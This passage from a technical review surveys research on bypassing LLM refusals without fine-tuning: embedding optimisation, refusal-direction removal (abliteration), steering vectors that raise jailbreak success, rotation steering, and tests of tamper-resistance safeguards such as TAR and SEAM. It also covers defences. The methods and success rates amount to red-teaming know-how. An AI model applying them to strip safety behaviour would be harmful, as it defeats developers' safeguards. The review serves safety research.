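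Llama and Gemma models don't have that final bias. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, showed that the second change can instead go into the network's last matrix in Llama, and in Gemma into a list of learned scale factors that multiply the network's output entry by entry. The Gemma formula divides by the entries of that output, so none of them may be zero. They tested this by asking a Gemma 3 model with a billion parameters for a weather forecast for Mars, written in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. At each step they computed new weights, removed the prompt and compared the next token with the one the original model produced with the prompt. The tokens always matched in 32-bit arithmetic. In a common 16-bit format, only 87.5 per cent matched because of rounding, but a more stable version of the formula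 raised this to 100 per cent.

Dherin and colleagues call the weight change "implicit" because no hardware carries it out. The model processes the prompt with its original weights, and $\Delta W$ describes a different computation that would have had the same result.

### Why the change doesn't last

The formula for $\Delta W$ contains $a$ and $d$, which differ from token to token. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) exttends the proof to every position in the text and finds that each position gets its own update. The result covers one step of generation. Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute the weights for every new token.

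The small example shows why one fixed matrix can't reproduce the context's effect on every token. Suppose a second token has $a = (2,0)$ and the context again adds $d = (0,1)$. The original model with the context computes $(2,1)$, but the earlier modified matrix gives $(2,2)$. No other fixed matrix can give the right output for both tokens, because a change to the matrix that adds $(0,1)$ to the output for $(1,0)$ must add $(0,2)$ to the output for $(2,0)$. A bias of $(0,1)$ would work for these two tokens, but not for a third to which the context adds something else.

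A prompt can be converted exactly and permanently into model parameters in one design, linearised attention. In ordinary attention, the context's influence depends on how its scores compare with those of all the other tokens. Linearised attention, a variant that needs less computation, can omit this comparison, so that each token simply adds its share to a running matrix. The context's share is then the same whatever request follows. In *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) computed that share once and stored it as a new bias term. They also showed that the existing matrices can't hold it in the simplest linear attention, because a request consisting of zeros makes those matrices give zero whatever their entries, while the context still contributes something. The conversion therefore adds parameters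 to the model, as an adapter would. For GPT-2, which uses ordinary attention, their conversion is only approximate.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, accepted an approximation and tried to make it good enough to use. They ran a model on examples of a task with and without an instruction and recorded $a_i$ and $d_i$ for each token. From these they computed one vector, the average of all the $d_i$, and one matrix $M$ that minimises

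$$\sum_i \|M a_i - W d_i\|^2.$$

$M$ is the best single least-squares substitute for all the separate updates. The researchers wrote both into the weights of Gemma 3 1B, layer by layer, and then gave the model the tasks without the instruction.

| Task | Original model with the instruction | Modified model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
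| French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Recalling 32 invented word pairs | 100% | 91% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

The modified model also did about as well as the original at rewriting toxic comments. The share still toxic fell from 90.5 to 6.2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for the original model given the instruction, though the modified model's rewrites were less close in meaning to the reference versions. Its recall of the invented pairs got much worse when the question was worded differently from the one in the examples, which Mazzawi and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

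None of these tasks involves a refusal, so it is unknown whether a jailbreak prompt would keep its effect when converted into a weight change. Anyone who can make that conversion has write access to the weights and could fine-tune the model instead. The attacker would also be making the prompt's effect permanent, and so would lose the advantage of leaving the weights unchanged.

### Adding a constant vector

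Steering with a constant vector is easier to make permanent because the vector doesn't depend on the token. Xu and colleagues showed that adding any vector $r$ at every position in one layer is the same as adding it to a bias. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) subtracts a vector at the start of a layer and notes that one can instead subtract it from the final bias of the previous layer's feed-forward network. The two changes are equivalent because the model adds that bias at every position, whatever the input.

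The equality fails if the operator adds $r$ only to the answer's tokens, or only when a request contains certain words, because a bias applies to every token of every request. The model also needs to have a bias in the right place. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) says that a constant offset can't go into the weights. This seems to contradict the 2024 paper because it refers to weight matrices, while the 2024 paper refers to biases. A matrix change that always added $r$ would need $\Delta W z = r$ for every incoming vector $z$. Doubling $z$ doubles the left side but not the right, so this works only if $r$ is zero. To store the vector in a Llama or Gemma model, someone would have to add a bias that the released model lacks.

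The effect of changing a matrix usually varies with the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which concerns image generators, describes the simplest case, a LoRA adapter made of one column and one row. The adapter always adds a multiple of the column, and the row determines that multiple for each input. *First-Order Steering* (2026) approximates such an adapter with the constant vector that fits best over a sample of activations. The two are equal only if the adapter adds the same amount for every input.

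Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared fine-tuning with a more flexible kind of steering, which multiplies the activations by a learned matrix. Small changes of the two kinds can have nearly the same effect, but the effects of larger changes diverge. A one-number version of their example is a layer that outputs $x + F(x)$, where $F(x)$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. Fine-tuning the last weight in $F$ can raise the output for $x=1$ from 2 to 3 while the output for $x=-1$ stays at $-1$. Steering multiplies the whole sum, so if it raises 2 to 3, it also turns $-1$ into $-1.5$. Each method can do something that the other can't, at least at this one place in the model. So even if a particular steering vector equals a particular bias, it doesn't follow that steering in general is equivalent to fine-tuning.

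### Removing a direction from everything the model writes

At each position a transformer keeps a running state, which researchers call the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding $e$, and each attention block and feed-forward network adds to it:

$$h = e + \sum_k W_k z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is what block $k$ has computed and $W_k$ is the matrix through which it writes to the state. Now take any direction $r$ of length one. The part of $h$ that lies along $r$ is $r(r^{\top}h)$, and subtracting it gives $(I - rr^{\top})h$. If $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2,1)$, for instance, then $r^{\top}h = 2$, and what remains is $(0.8, -0.6)$. Because the subtraction is linear, it applies to each term of the sum separately:

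$$(I - rr^{\top})h = (I - rr^{\top})e + \sum_k \big(W_k - rr^{\top}W_k\big) z_k.$$

One can therefore replace every $W_k$ with $W_k - rr^{\top}W_k$, and change every embedding in the same way, without editing the state. The first block then reads the same state as in the steered model, so it computes the same $z_1$ and writes the same vector, and the same holds for every later layer. The steered model's software removes $r$ again after each block, but this has no effect because the state already has no component along $r$.

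*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) calls the two versions "mathematically identical in effect" but says they correspond to different threat models. One is a temporary intervention in the running software, and the other is a lasting change to the weights. The abliteration that Kuo and colleagues studied changes the weights.

The equality holds only if $r$ is also projected out of any biases that write to the running state. Gemma multiplies each entry of the network's output by a separate scale factor before adding the output to the state, and this can reintroduce $r$. For example, if $r$ points along $(1,1)$, the vector $(1,-1)$ has no component along $r$, but scale factors of 2 and 1 turn it into $(2,-1)$, which has one. Projecting $r$ out of Gemma's matrices therefore only approximates removing it from the state.

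The equality also fails when the edit removes only a fraction of the component along $r$, as Glass and colleagues do for some models. An edit to the weights reduces each contribution once, whereas software that halves the state's component along $r$ after every block halves the early contributions repeatedly. If an embedding contributes 4 along $r$, halving it in the weights leaves 2, but halving the state's component three times leaves only 0.5 of that contribution.

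Editing a single layer is related but gives a different result. Let $r = (0,1)$, and suppose the state is $(0,3)$, one block adds $(1,2)$ and the next adds $(1,1)$. For simplicity, assume the blocks add the same vectors whatever the edit.

| Intervention | Final state |
|---|---|
| None | $(2,6)$ |
| Project $r$ out of the first block's matrix only | $(2,4)$ |
| Remove $r$ from the state once, after the first block | $(2,1)$ |
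| Remove $r$ from the state throughout, or from everything that writes to it | $(2,0)$ |

If $r$ is removed only once, the second block writes some of it back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore removed its direction at all 80 layers of a model. *Centered Ablation* (2026) points out that an edit after the last layer changes the scores for the next token but can influence later tokens only through the token the model picks, because attention never reads the state at that point.

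### Whether a text prompt can do what steering does

A user who can only send text to a hosted model can change its activations through the prompt but can't steer them directly. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt produces the same state as a given steering vector. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered state would have to equal one of them exactly. For models with random starting weights and ordinary training, the probability of this is zero, both for random vectors and for vectors computed from the model's own activations. Even if someone chooses a vector that forces a match at one position, the states differ again at the next.

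Mishra and colleagues conclude that success at steering a model is not evidence that its users can get the same behaviour with text, and they want evaluators to report the two separately. This is good advice, because steering needs access that these users lack. Their theorem supports it less than it seems to, because the theorem concerns exact equality of internal states and so applies even to a steering vector too small to change any word of the answer. In a diagram caption, they go further and write that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". This doesn't follow, because very different internal states can lead to the same text, and they acknowledge that text jailbreaks may succeed by other routes. They also leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered state, and their proof doesn't account for rounding in real hardware.

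In the models that Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem covers, a soft prompt (a set of input vectors) can produce any given state in a single pass, including a steered one. The vectors that produce a steered state won't be the embeddings of any text.

### What "weights unchanged" can guarantee

A model whose weight file matches the original will compute what it computed in the developer's tests if it receives the same inputs and runs in the same software with nothing added. Attackers who leave the weights unchanged alter these other conditions. A developer therefore can't conclude that a model is still safe just because it passed its safety tests and its weights haven't changed.

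However, the proof does not show that prompts are as dangerous as fine-tuning. Every prompt, even a request for a weather forecast, is equivalent to some change in the weights, so an implicit update is no sign of an attack. The proof also gives a matching weight change for any context, but does not guarantee that some context will match a given harmful weight change. Wang and colleagues give single-layer examples of weight changes that no context can match.

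Two changes with the same effect on an answer can also differ in how long they last and who can notice them. The implicit update lasts only as long as the context. An application can make the effect as lasting as an edit by putting the same text before every request, but the provider can still read that text.

Anyone running a downloaded model can either remove a direction from the running state, which leaves the file matching the developer's fingerprint, or project the same direction out of the matrices, after which the file no longer matches. Under the conditions above, both versions give the same answers apart from rounding. A check or legal rule based on whether the weights were modified would treat the two versions differently, although they are equally safe or unsafe to use.

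## Experiments that alter embeddings and activations

A change to a model's activations can have the same effect as a change to its weights, but the algebra behind this equivalence doesn't show how easy it is to find a change that defeats a refusal. Researchers have measured this on open-weight models by keeping the weights fixed, altering either the vectors that enter the first layer or the activations further in, and counting how many harmful requests the model answers.

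### Optimising the vectors that enter the model

In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues added between one and twenty free vectors to each harmful request and optimised them until the model was likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help. The search was fast because vectors, unlike tokens, can be changed gradually. It took nine steps on average for a single request, which they estimate is about ten thousand times faster than comparable searches for prompts made of tokens.

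The experiments covered four models of about seven billion parameters each: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard, which is a safety classifier. At least 99.4 per cent of the requests got at least one answer without a refusal phrase during the search. For Llama 2, the rate was 68.5 per cent when only the first answer that opened as intended counted. The higher figure is closer to what an attacker with a downloaded copy could achieve, because they can try as often as they like.

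They also optimised a single set of vectors on 130 requests and tested it on 390 others. On Llama 2, it succeeded on 88.8 per cent of the new requests after 30 steps and 93.6 per cent after 90. Fine-tuning took 50 steps to reach the first rate. The search also used less memory than fine-tuning and needed no examples of harmful text. So even if a developer could make Llama 2 impossible to fine-tune, attackers would still have a method that requires no more resources. The success on new requests suggests that many of Llama 2's refusals share a mechanism.

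Schwinn and colleagues then attacked models that had gone through unlearning, including a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The original model correctly answered 19 of 55 questions about the books, and the unlearned model answered 2. The best attack got correct answers to 17. Free vectors can carry the content they seem to extract, as Jiang and Haghtalab later demonstrated with GPT-2. But Schwinn and colleagues optimized theirs only to elicit an opening phrase that didn't contain the answer, and vectors fitted to some of the questions worked nearly as well on the rest, so the answers probably came from the weights.

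However, the attack accounts for only part of this result. A question counted as answered if any of many attempts was right, while the original model had one attempt at each question. When asked each question 100 times with no added vectors, the unlearned model scored 27.8 per cent, compared with 30.9 per cent for the best attack. Combining the two methods gave 38.2 per cent, more than the original model scored in one attempt. Unlearning had made many of the correct answers rarer without removing them. A second test used facts about invented authors, which the model could have learned only from the researchers' training. The attack raised the overlap between the model's wording and the correct answers from below 0.3 to about 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

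Embedding attacks have since become a routine test. Both Che and colleagues and TamperBench include them, and Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem has made their high success rates less surprising. Much of the newer work instead changes activations in later layers, often with vectors that were not designed as attacks.

### Steering vectors with side effects on refusal

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited a widely used steering method, contrastive activation addition. It starts from multiple-choice questions $p_i$ in which one answer, $y_i^+$, shows some trait, such as sycophancy, and another, $y_i^-$, shows its opposite. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations that the two answers produce:

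$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(p_i, y_i^+) - h(p_i, y_i^-)\big].$$

The operator then adds $mv$ to the activations in one layer. A positive strength $m$ pushes the model towards the trait, and a negative one pushes it away.

Li and colleagues made vectors for nine traits, none of which is explicitly about refusing. They applied these vectors to six models: Llama 2 and Gemma, each with 7 billion parameters, and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion. They then sent the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, either on their own or inside one of two simple text attacks. One attack asks the model to begin with a given sentence, and the other forbids the usual wording of a refusal.

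According to the paper's abstract, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 per cent and lowered it by up to 50 per cent. These are percentage points, because Li and colleagues define the change as a difference between two rates:

$$\Delta \mathrm{ASR} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{steered}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

If the starting rate were 20 per cent, for example, an increase of 57 percentage points would raise it to 77 per cent, while a relative increase of 57 per cent would raise it only to about 31 per cent.

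Steering changed the rate most when it was combined with a text attack. On plain requests it typically moved the rate by less than 15 points, but with a text attack it often raised the rate by more than 30. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average change over all traits and strengths was 3.3 points on plain requests and 20.6 points when the request also specified the opening sentence. The paper's opening illustration shows the same model rising from 4 to 42 per cent with steering alone, which must be far from typical. A steered model can therefore look almost normal in a test that uses only plain harmful requests and still be much easier to jailbreak.

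A trait's name does not reliably predict how steering towards it affects safety. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised the attack success rate, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems lowered it. Li and colleagues attribute this to how closely each vector aligns with the model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. They measure alignment by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. When the request dictated the opening sentence of the reply, the correlation between this similarity and the vector's effect on attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, although each figure rests on only nine vectors. The smallest model showed no such correlation under that attack.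 In the largest, each additional 0.1 of cosine similarity was associated with a drop of about 19 points in attack success per unit of steering strength.

Li and colleagues then projected the refusal direction out of each steering vector, leaving the model's own activations alone. If the overlap fully explained the effect, this should have eliminated it. In the models above three billion parameters, the average effect typically fell by only 15 to 25 per cent. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves further directions, or that later layers restore the part they removed. The overlap may also be correlated with another property of the vectors that contributes more to the effect. An operator therefore can't make a steering vector safe just by removing this component.

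Vectors that lower attack success can also make a model less useful. One that steered models towards opposing LGBTQ rights made them refuse more harmful requests, but it also sharply increased refusals of harmless ones.

### Useful vectors that weaken safety by accident

The operator of a hosted model may steer it to make it more useful. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects safety when the attacker can only send text. They made one vector to make models more compliant, using 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and an agreeing opening. They made another from 400 instructions with and without a request for JSON, a structured format that software can read. They applied both vectors to Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models with seven or eight billion parameters.

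Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector reduced Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18 to 1 per cent, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2's share of valid JSON from 61 to 74 per cent. But they also made the models answer more of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, another public test set, even without a text attack. The share answered rose from 2 to 38.5 per cent for Llama 3 with the compliance vector, and from 0 to 11.5 per cent for Llama 2 with the JSON vector. An operator who used the compliance vector on Llama 3 would have made it much less safe for almost no gain, because it had refused only 2 per cent of harmless requests without the vector.

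Xiong and colleagues also ran three automated text attacks, CoP, PAIR and TAP, which repeatedly rewrite a request based on the model's answers. The attack success rates for Llama 2 were as follows.

| Text attack | Harmful requests | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

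The PAIR and TAP tests used few requests. The doubling under PAIR amounts to five more successes, and the JSON vector added only two.

The compliance vector's effect was partly intended. Xiong and colleagues computed a refusal direction and reversed its sign, and they acknowledge that they aimed to suppress refusals of harmless requests. The JSON vector is better evidence that steering can weaken refusals by accident, since neither its purpose nor its data involved refusals. A likely reason for its effect is that refusals usually show in the first few tokens, where Xiong and colleagues found the largest differences between the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models. An answer that starts as a JSON structure doesn't start with an apology, and the model then tends to continue as it began.

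On two-dimensional maps of the activations, about 60 per cent of the harmful requests moved to the harmless side under either vector. Such maps distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the change in the first tokens.

An operator in this position would find nothing wrong with the model file, and safety tests of the unsteered model would no longer show how the service behaves. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model with attacks before release, and again whenever the vector, its strength or the layer changes. The same advice applies to anyone who downloads someone else's published vector. In a preliminary test, Xiong and colleagues also found that a compliance vector made from a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts did less damage.

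### How far steering reaches

Steering seems weaker in some experiments on reasoning models, which write a chain of thought (the trace) before they answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests that an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model always refused. They steered the model away from its refusal direction and varied what happened to the trace. Compliance depended on which layer they steered, and the table gives the peak rates.

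| Reasoning trace | Steering during the answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original trace, which ends in a refusal | No | 0% |
| Original trace, held fixed | Yes | 39% or 43%, depending on the vector |
| No trace | Yes | 70% |
| New trace, written under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Trace written under steering, then reused | No | 48% |

Steering failed on more than half the requests when the original trace was left in place and worked better when it was removed, so the written reasoning helps maintain the refusal. But an attacker who controls the software has no reason to keep a trace that the model wrote before steering began. If the model writes a new trace under steering, compliance reaches 94 per cent, which Yang and colleagues say matches what steering usually achieves in models that don't reason first. The lower figures help explain how refusal works in this model, but they aren't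 evidence that it resists steering. The 48 per cent in the last row came from text alone, so inserting a trace could help even an attacker who can't alter the activations. All these results come from one small model, and the researchers didn't test whether they hold for others.

Refusal may involve more than one direction, which is another possible limit. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, vague requests and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly different.

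Despite this, adding any of them had much the same result. At the strength Joad and colleagues report for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92 per cent of both harmful and harmless prompts, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. Removing any one of the eleven directions from Gemma reversed at most 14.1 per cent of its refusals of harmful prompts, but removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds reversed 81.1 per cent. Removing the mixed direction reversed 69.5 per cent in Llama 3 and 87.1 per cent in Qwen, although removing one of the single directions in Qwen also reversed 73.5 per cent.

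This qualifies the 2024 finding that a single direction mediates refusal, but it offers developers little protection, because the mixed direction is still a single direction and removing it prevents most refusals.

An attacker also isn't limited to adding or removing a direction. If the operator adds a vector that is too small, the behaviour doesn't change, and one that is too large can push the activations so far from their usual range that the model stops writing sensibly. Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, avoid this by rotating the activations, which leaves their length unchanged:

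$$\tilde{x} = x + B(Q - I)B^{\top}x.$$

The columns of $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span a small subspace, and $Q$ is a rotation within it. The part of $x$ outside the subspace stays unchanged. Both matrices are trained while the model's weights stay frozen. On a DeepSeek model whose activations have 3,584 entries, a two-dimensional subspace had almost no effect, but a few dozen dimensions were enough to control refusals.

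A small Qwen model hardened with the EASE method refused all 200 harmful prompts in the test, as well as 12 of 50 harmless ones. The rotation got unsafe answers to 89 per cent of the harmful prompts according to one judge and 97 per cent according to another, while three other steering methods got none. A developer who had tested only those three would have concluded that the model was immune to steering.

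Even so, Bunin and colleagues do not claim that a single direction is insufficient to control refusal. Their solutions were nearly perpendicular to the usual refusal direction, but two unrelated directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. On the DeepSeek model, optimising a single direction worked almost as well as the rotation, producing 84 per cent unsafe answers compared with 90.

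None of these steering studies tested a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and several of the models date from 2023 or 2024. The mechanisms may well carry over to the latest open-weight models, but there is less reason to expect the same rates.

### When a judge counts a broken answer as harmful

Most of these rates depend on a judge, usually another language model that labels each answer safe or unsafe. Changing activations can also leave a model unable to write sentences, and judges don't always recognise this. Bunin and colleagues found an extreme case when they applied a rival method, Spherical Steering, as a defence to the hardened Qwen model, which had previously given no unsafe answers. Afterwards, one judge labelled 43 per cent of the answers unsafe and the other 81 per cent. One such answer was the word "inference" followed by 253 spaces.

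Tests of general ability showed that the defence had broken the model. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, had risen from 9.5 to 1,008, and its accuracy on school science questions had fallen from 57 to 38 per cent. From the judges' labels alone, the defence would have appeared to make a safe model dangerous.

The same problem can inflate a baseline. Before any steering, a Falcon model without safety training had an unsafe rate of 73 per cent, but much of its output was unrelated to the request. In one case it answered a request for malicious software with unrelated Java code, which the judge labelled unsafe. The rise to 92 per cent under the rotation is therefore hard to interpret.

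Simpler measures can fail in the same direction. Schwinn and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so nonsense or an unusually worded refusal would also count. In their study of the reasoning model, Yang and colleagues compared such a list with human labels for 50 answers. The list detected only 36 per cent of the refusals, while a safety classifier detected 84 per cent. Schwinn and colleagues partly addressed the problem by also measuring perplexity and toxicity. Under attack, the text had lower perplexity than before and, in three of the four models, significantly higher toxicity scores, so the attack evidently produced more than gibberish.

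Li and colleagues gave their judge a third label for incomprehensible answers and left those answers out of the calculation:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{harmful answers}}{\text{all answers} - \text{incomprehensible answers}}.$$

Leaving out incomprehensible answers stops them from counting as successes, but the resulting rate can mislead if most answers are left out. If 90 out of 100 answers were incomprehensible and 5 of the other 10 were harmful, the formula would give 50 per cent. Researchers who use it should also report how many answers they left out. Li and colleagues did so, and the share was below 5 per cent in 99.8 per cent of their result files.

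A coherent and harmful-looking answer may still be wrong. Schwinn and colleagues point out that attack studies generally don't check whether the model's instructions are correct. They also say that they didn't test whether forcing a model to begin by agreeing makes it invent more. A high attack success rate is therefore good evidence that refusals have failed, but much weaker evidence that the attacker has obtained instructions that work.

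### The same methods as defences

An operator can also alter embeddings and activations to make a frozen model refuse more reliably. Like safety classifiers, these defences protect only the copies that the operator runs.

Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Sysformer*, attached a small trainable network to the input of five open-weight models. For each request, the network reads the user's text and adjusts the embeddings of the system prompt, which normally stay the same for every user. The training loss is a weighted sum:

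$$L = w_1 L_{\text{refuse}} + w_2 L_{\text{comply}} + w_3 L_{\text{classify}} + w_4 L_{\text{preserve}}.$$

The first two terms reward refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The third makes the two kinds of request easier to tell apart in the model's last layer, and the fourth keeps the new system prompt close to the original.

This worked well on plain requests. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini went from refusing 10 per cent of harmful requests to refusing 90 per cent, although its refusals of harmless ones also rose, from 3 to 20 per cent. Llama 2 had been refusing too many harmless requests, and its refusals of these fell from 70 to 7 per cent, while its refusals of harmful ones fell from 100 to 90 per cent. These tests used only 30 requests of each kind. In six of ten comparisons, Sysformer separated harmful from harmless requests at least as well as LoRA adapters that Sharma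 and colleagues trained.

Sysformer, however, gave no clear improvement against jailbreaks until the researchers added examples of six attacks to its training. Even then, on a set of attacks that included 22 it hadn't encountered, the average refusal rate ranged from 48 per cent for Zephyr, another open-weight model, to 73 per cent for Mistral. The rates for the six familiar attacks were similar, so the defence generalised to new attacks, but its refusal rates were modest on both. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that letting a user's text influence the system prompt could create a new weakness, which they leave for later study.

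Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, do without a trained network and run a new search for each request. The model first writes an answer, and OpenAI's moderation service scores it in 13 categories of harm. The highest score is the loss $\Phi(X)$, where $X$ stands for the embeddings of the user's prompt. Since they can't compute how $\Phi$ responds to small changes in $X$, they estimate it by trying random changes $U_i$ of size $\mu$:

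$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i.$$

A change that makes the answer more harmful pulls $g$ in the direction of that change, and the search then moves $X$ the opposite way. On five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, this removed nearly every answer that the service had flagged, typically within two steps. The test prompts included 2,000 jailbreaks. However, each step requires the model to write several extra answers.

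The measurement problem also applies here, in reverse, because the search minimises the same score that defines success, and an empty or evasive answer would also score low. Saglam and Kalogerias report that answers which were already safe kept their substance, which is plausible because the search stops once the score falls below 0.1. They also limited each answer to 128 tokens, so the results don't cover harm that appears later in a long answer. Bunin and colleagues used their rotation defensively and cut the DeepSeek model's unsafe answers from 52 per cent to almost none, but they say they didn't test it against adaptive attacks or measure how often the model refused harmless requests.

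In every case that Saglam and Kalogerias examined, each adjusted embedding was still closest to that of its original token. Converting the vectors back into text would therefore give the user's prompt exactly as typed, even though the model had answered differently. An attacker who could supply vectors to a model could presumably hide a change in the same way from a provider who checked only the corresponding text.

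## Tests of safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning

Defences that depend on the operator don't help a developer who publishes a model's weights. Most research on safeguards built into the weights has assumed that the attacker will fine-tune the model. TAR and SEAM, two prominent examples, try to make the released weights a bad starting point for harmful training. These safeguards may not affect an attacker who never trains the model.

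### TAR: training against simulated attackers

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. They then train it further against simulated attackers. In each round, the software fine-tunes a copy of the current weights $\theta$ on harmful data for several steps and measures how the attacked copy, $\mathrm{attack}(\theta)$, behaves. It then adjusts $\theta$ so that the same attack would have produced a safer model. The objective is

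$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\mathrm{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where the two $\lambda$s set the balance between safety and usefulness. When the safeguard is refusal, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attacked copy prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. The second term keeps the model useful on harmless text $x$:

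$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2.$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, and the squared-distance term keeps the activations $h$ close to those of $\theta_0$, the model before this stage of training.

Optimising the first term exactly would require tracing how each change in $\theta$ affects every later step of the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues avoid this by treating the attack as a fixed shift added to $\theta$. They compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones.

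The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ matters a good deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to withhold dangerous knowledge by maximising the attacker's loss, the loss jumped during the first few steps of an attack and then quickly fell. Making the attacked model's predictions as uncertain as possible worked better, and eventually held back the simulated attacker at every step. In tests with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of them not used in training, they found resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps. They state that they considered only attackers who fine-tune, not those who use text jailbreaks.

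### SEAM: making harmful training destructive

SEAM lets the attacker train but tries to ensure that the result is useless. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, compare two gradients, each of which shows how a loss responds to small changes in the weights. One, $g_a$, is for harmful answers and the other, $g_b$, for harmless ones. The self-destructive loss is their cosine similarity:

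$$L_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}.$$

Training pushes the cosine similarity between the two gradients towards −1, where they point in opposite directions. An attacker's step of size $\eta$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_a$, where $g_a$ is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers. If $g_b$ is the gradient of the loss on harmless answers, the step changes that loss by about $-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$. With $g_a = (1,0)$, $g_b = (-0.8, 0.6)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the loss on harmful answers falls by about 0.1 and the loss on harmless answers rises by about 0.08, so the model becomes more compliant with harmful requests but worse at harmless ones.

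A short attack might not do enough damage, so SEAM has two further terms:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta L_{\text{sd}}(\theta).$$

The unlearning loss $L_{\text{ul}}$ makes harmful answers less likely, so the attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and damages the model more. The utility loss $L_{\text{up}}$ rewards refusals, written by GPT-4o, of the same harmful requests. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, SEAM models stayed mostly harmless under weak fine-tuning attacks and collapsed under strong ones.

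Neither mechanism operates when the weights stay fixed. TAR's first term concerns the weights an attacker would reach by training, and SEAM's gradients do damage only if someone uses them to update the weights. Both methods also train the model to refuse, which may help against other attacks, but neither objective tests those refusals against a prefilled answer or a change to the activations.

### Attacks that need no training

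Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM against prefilling and abliteration, the removal of a refusal direction. They trained their own versions of both safeguards on Anthropic's public data about helpful and harmless answers, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and small Qwen and Gemma models. The harmful requests came from the public test sets BeaverTails, AdvBench and HarmBench. HarmBench's judge, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters trained for this task, classified each request and its answer together as harmful or not.

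The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Two cells hold two figures each because the paper reports conflicting values for them.

| Test set | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Refusal direction removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Refusal training only | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
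| AdvBench | Refusal training only | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 or 68 | 43 |
| HarmBench | Refusal training only | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 or 77 | 38 |

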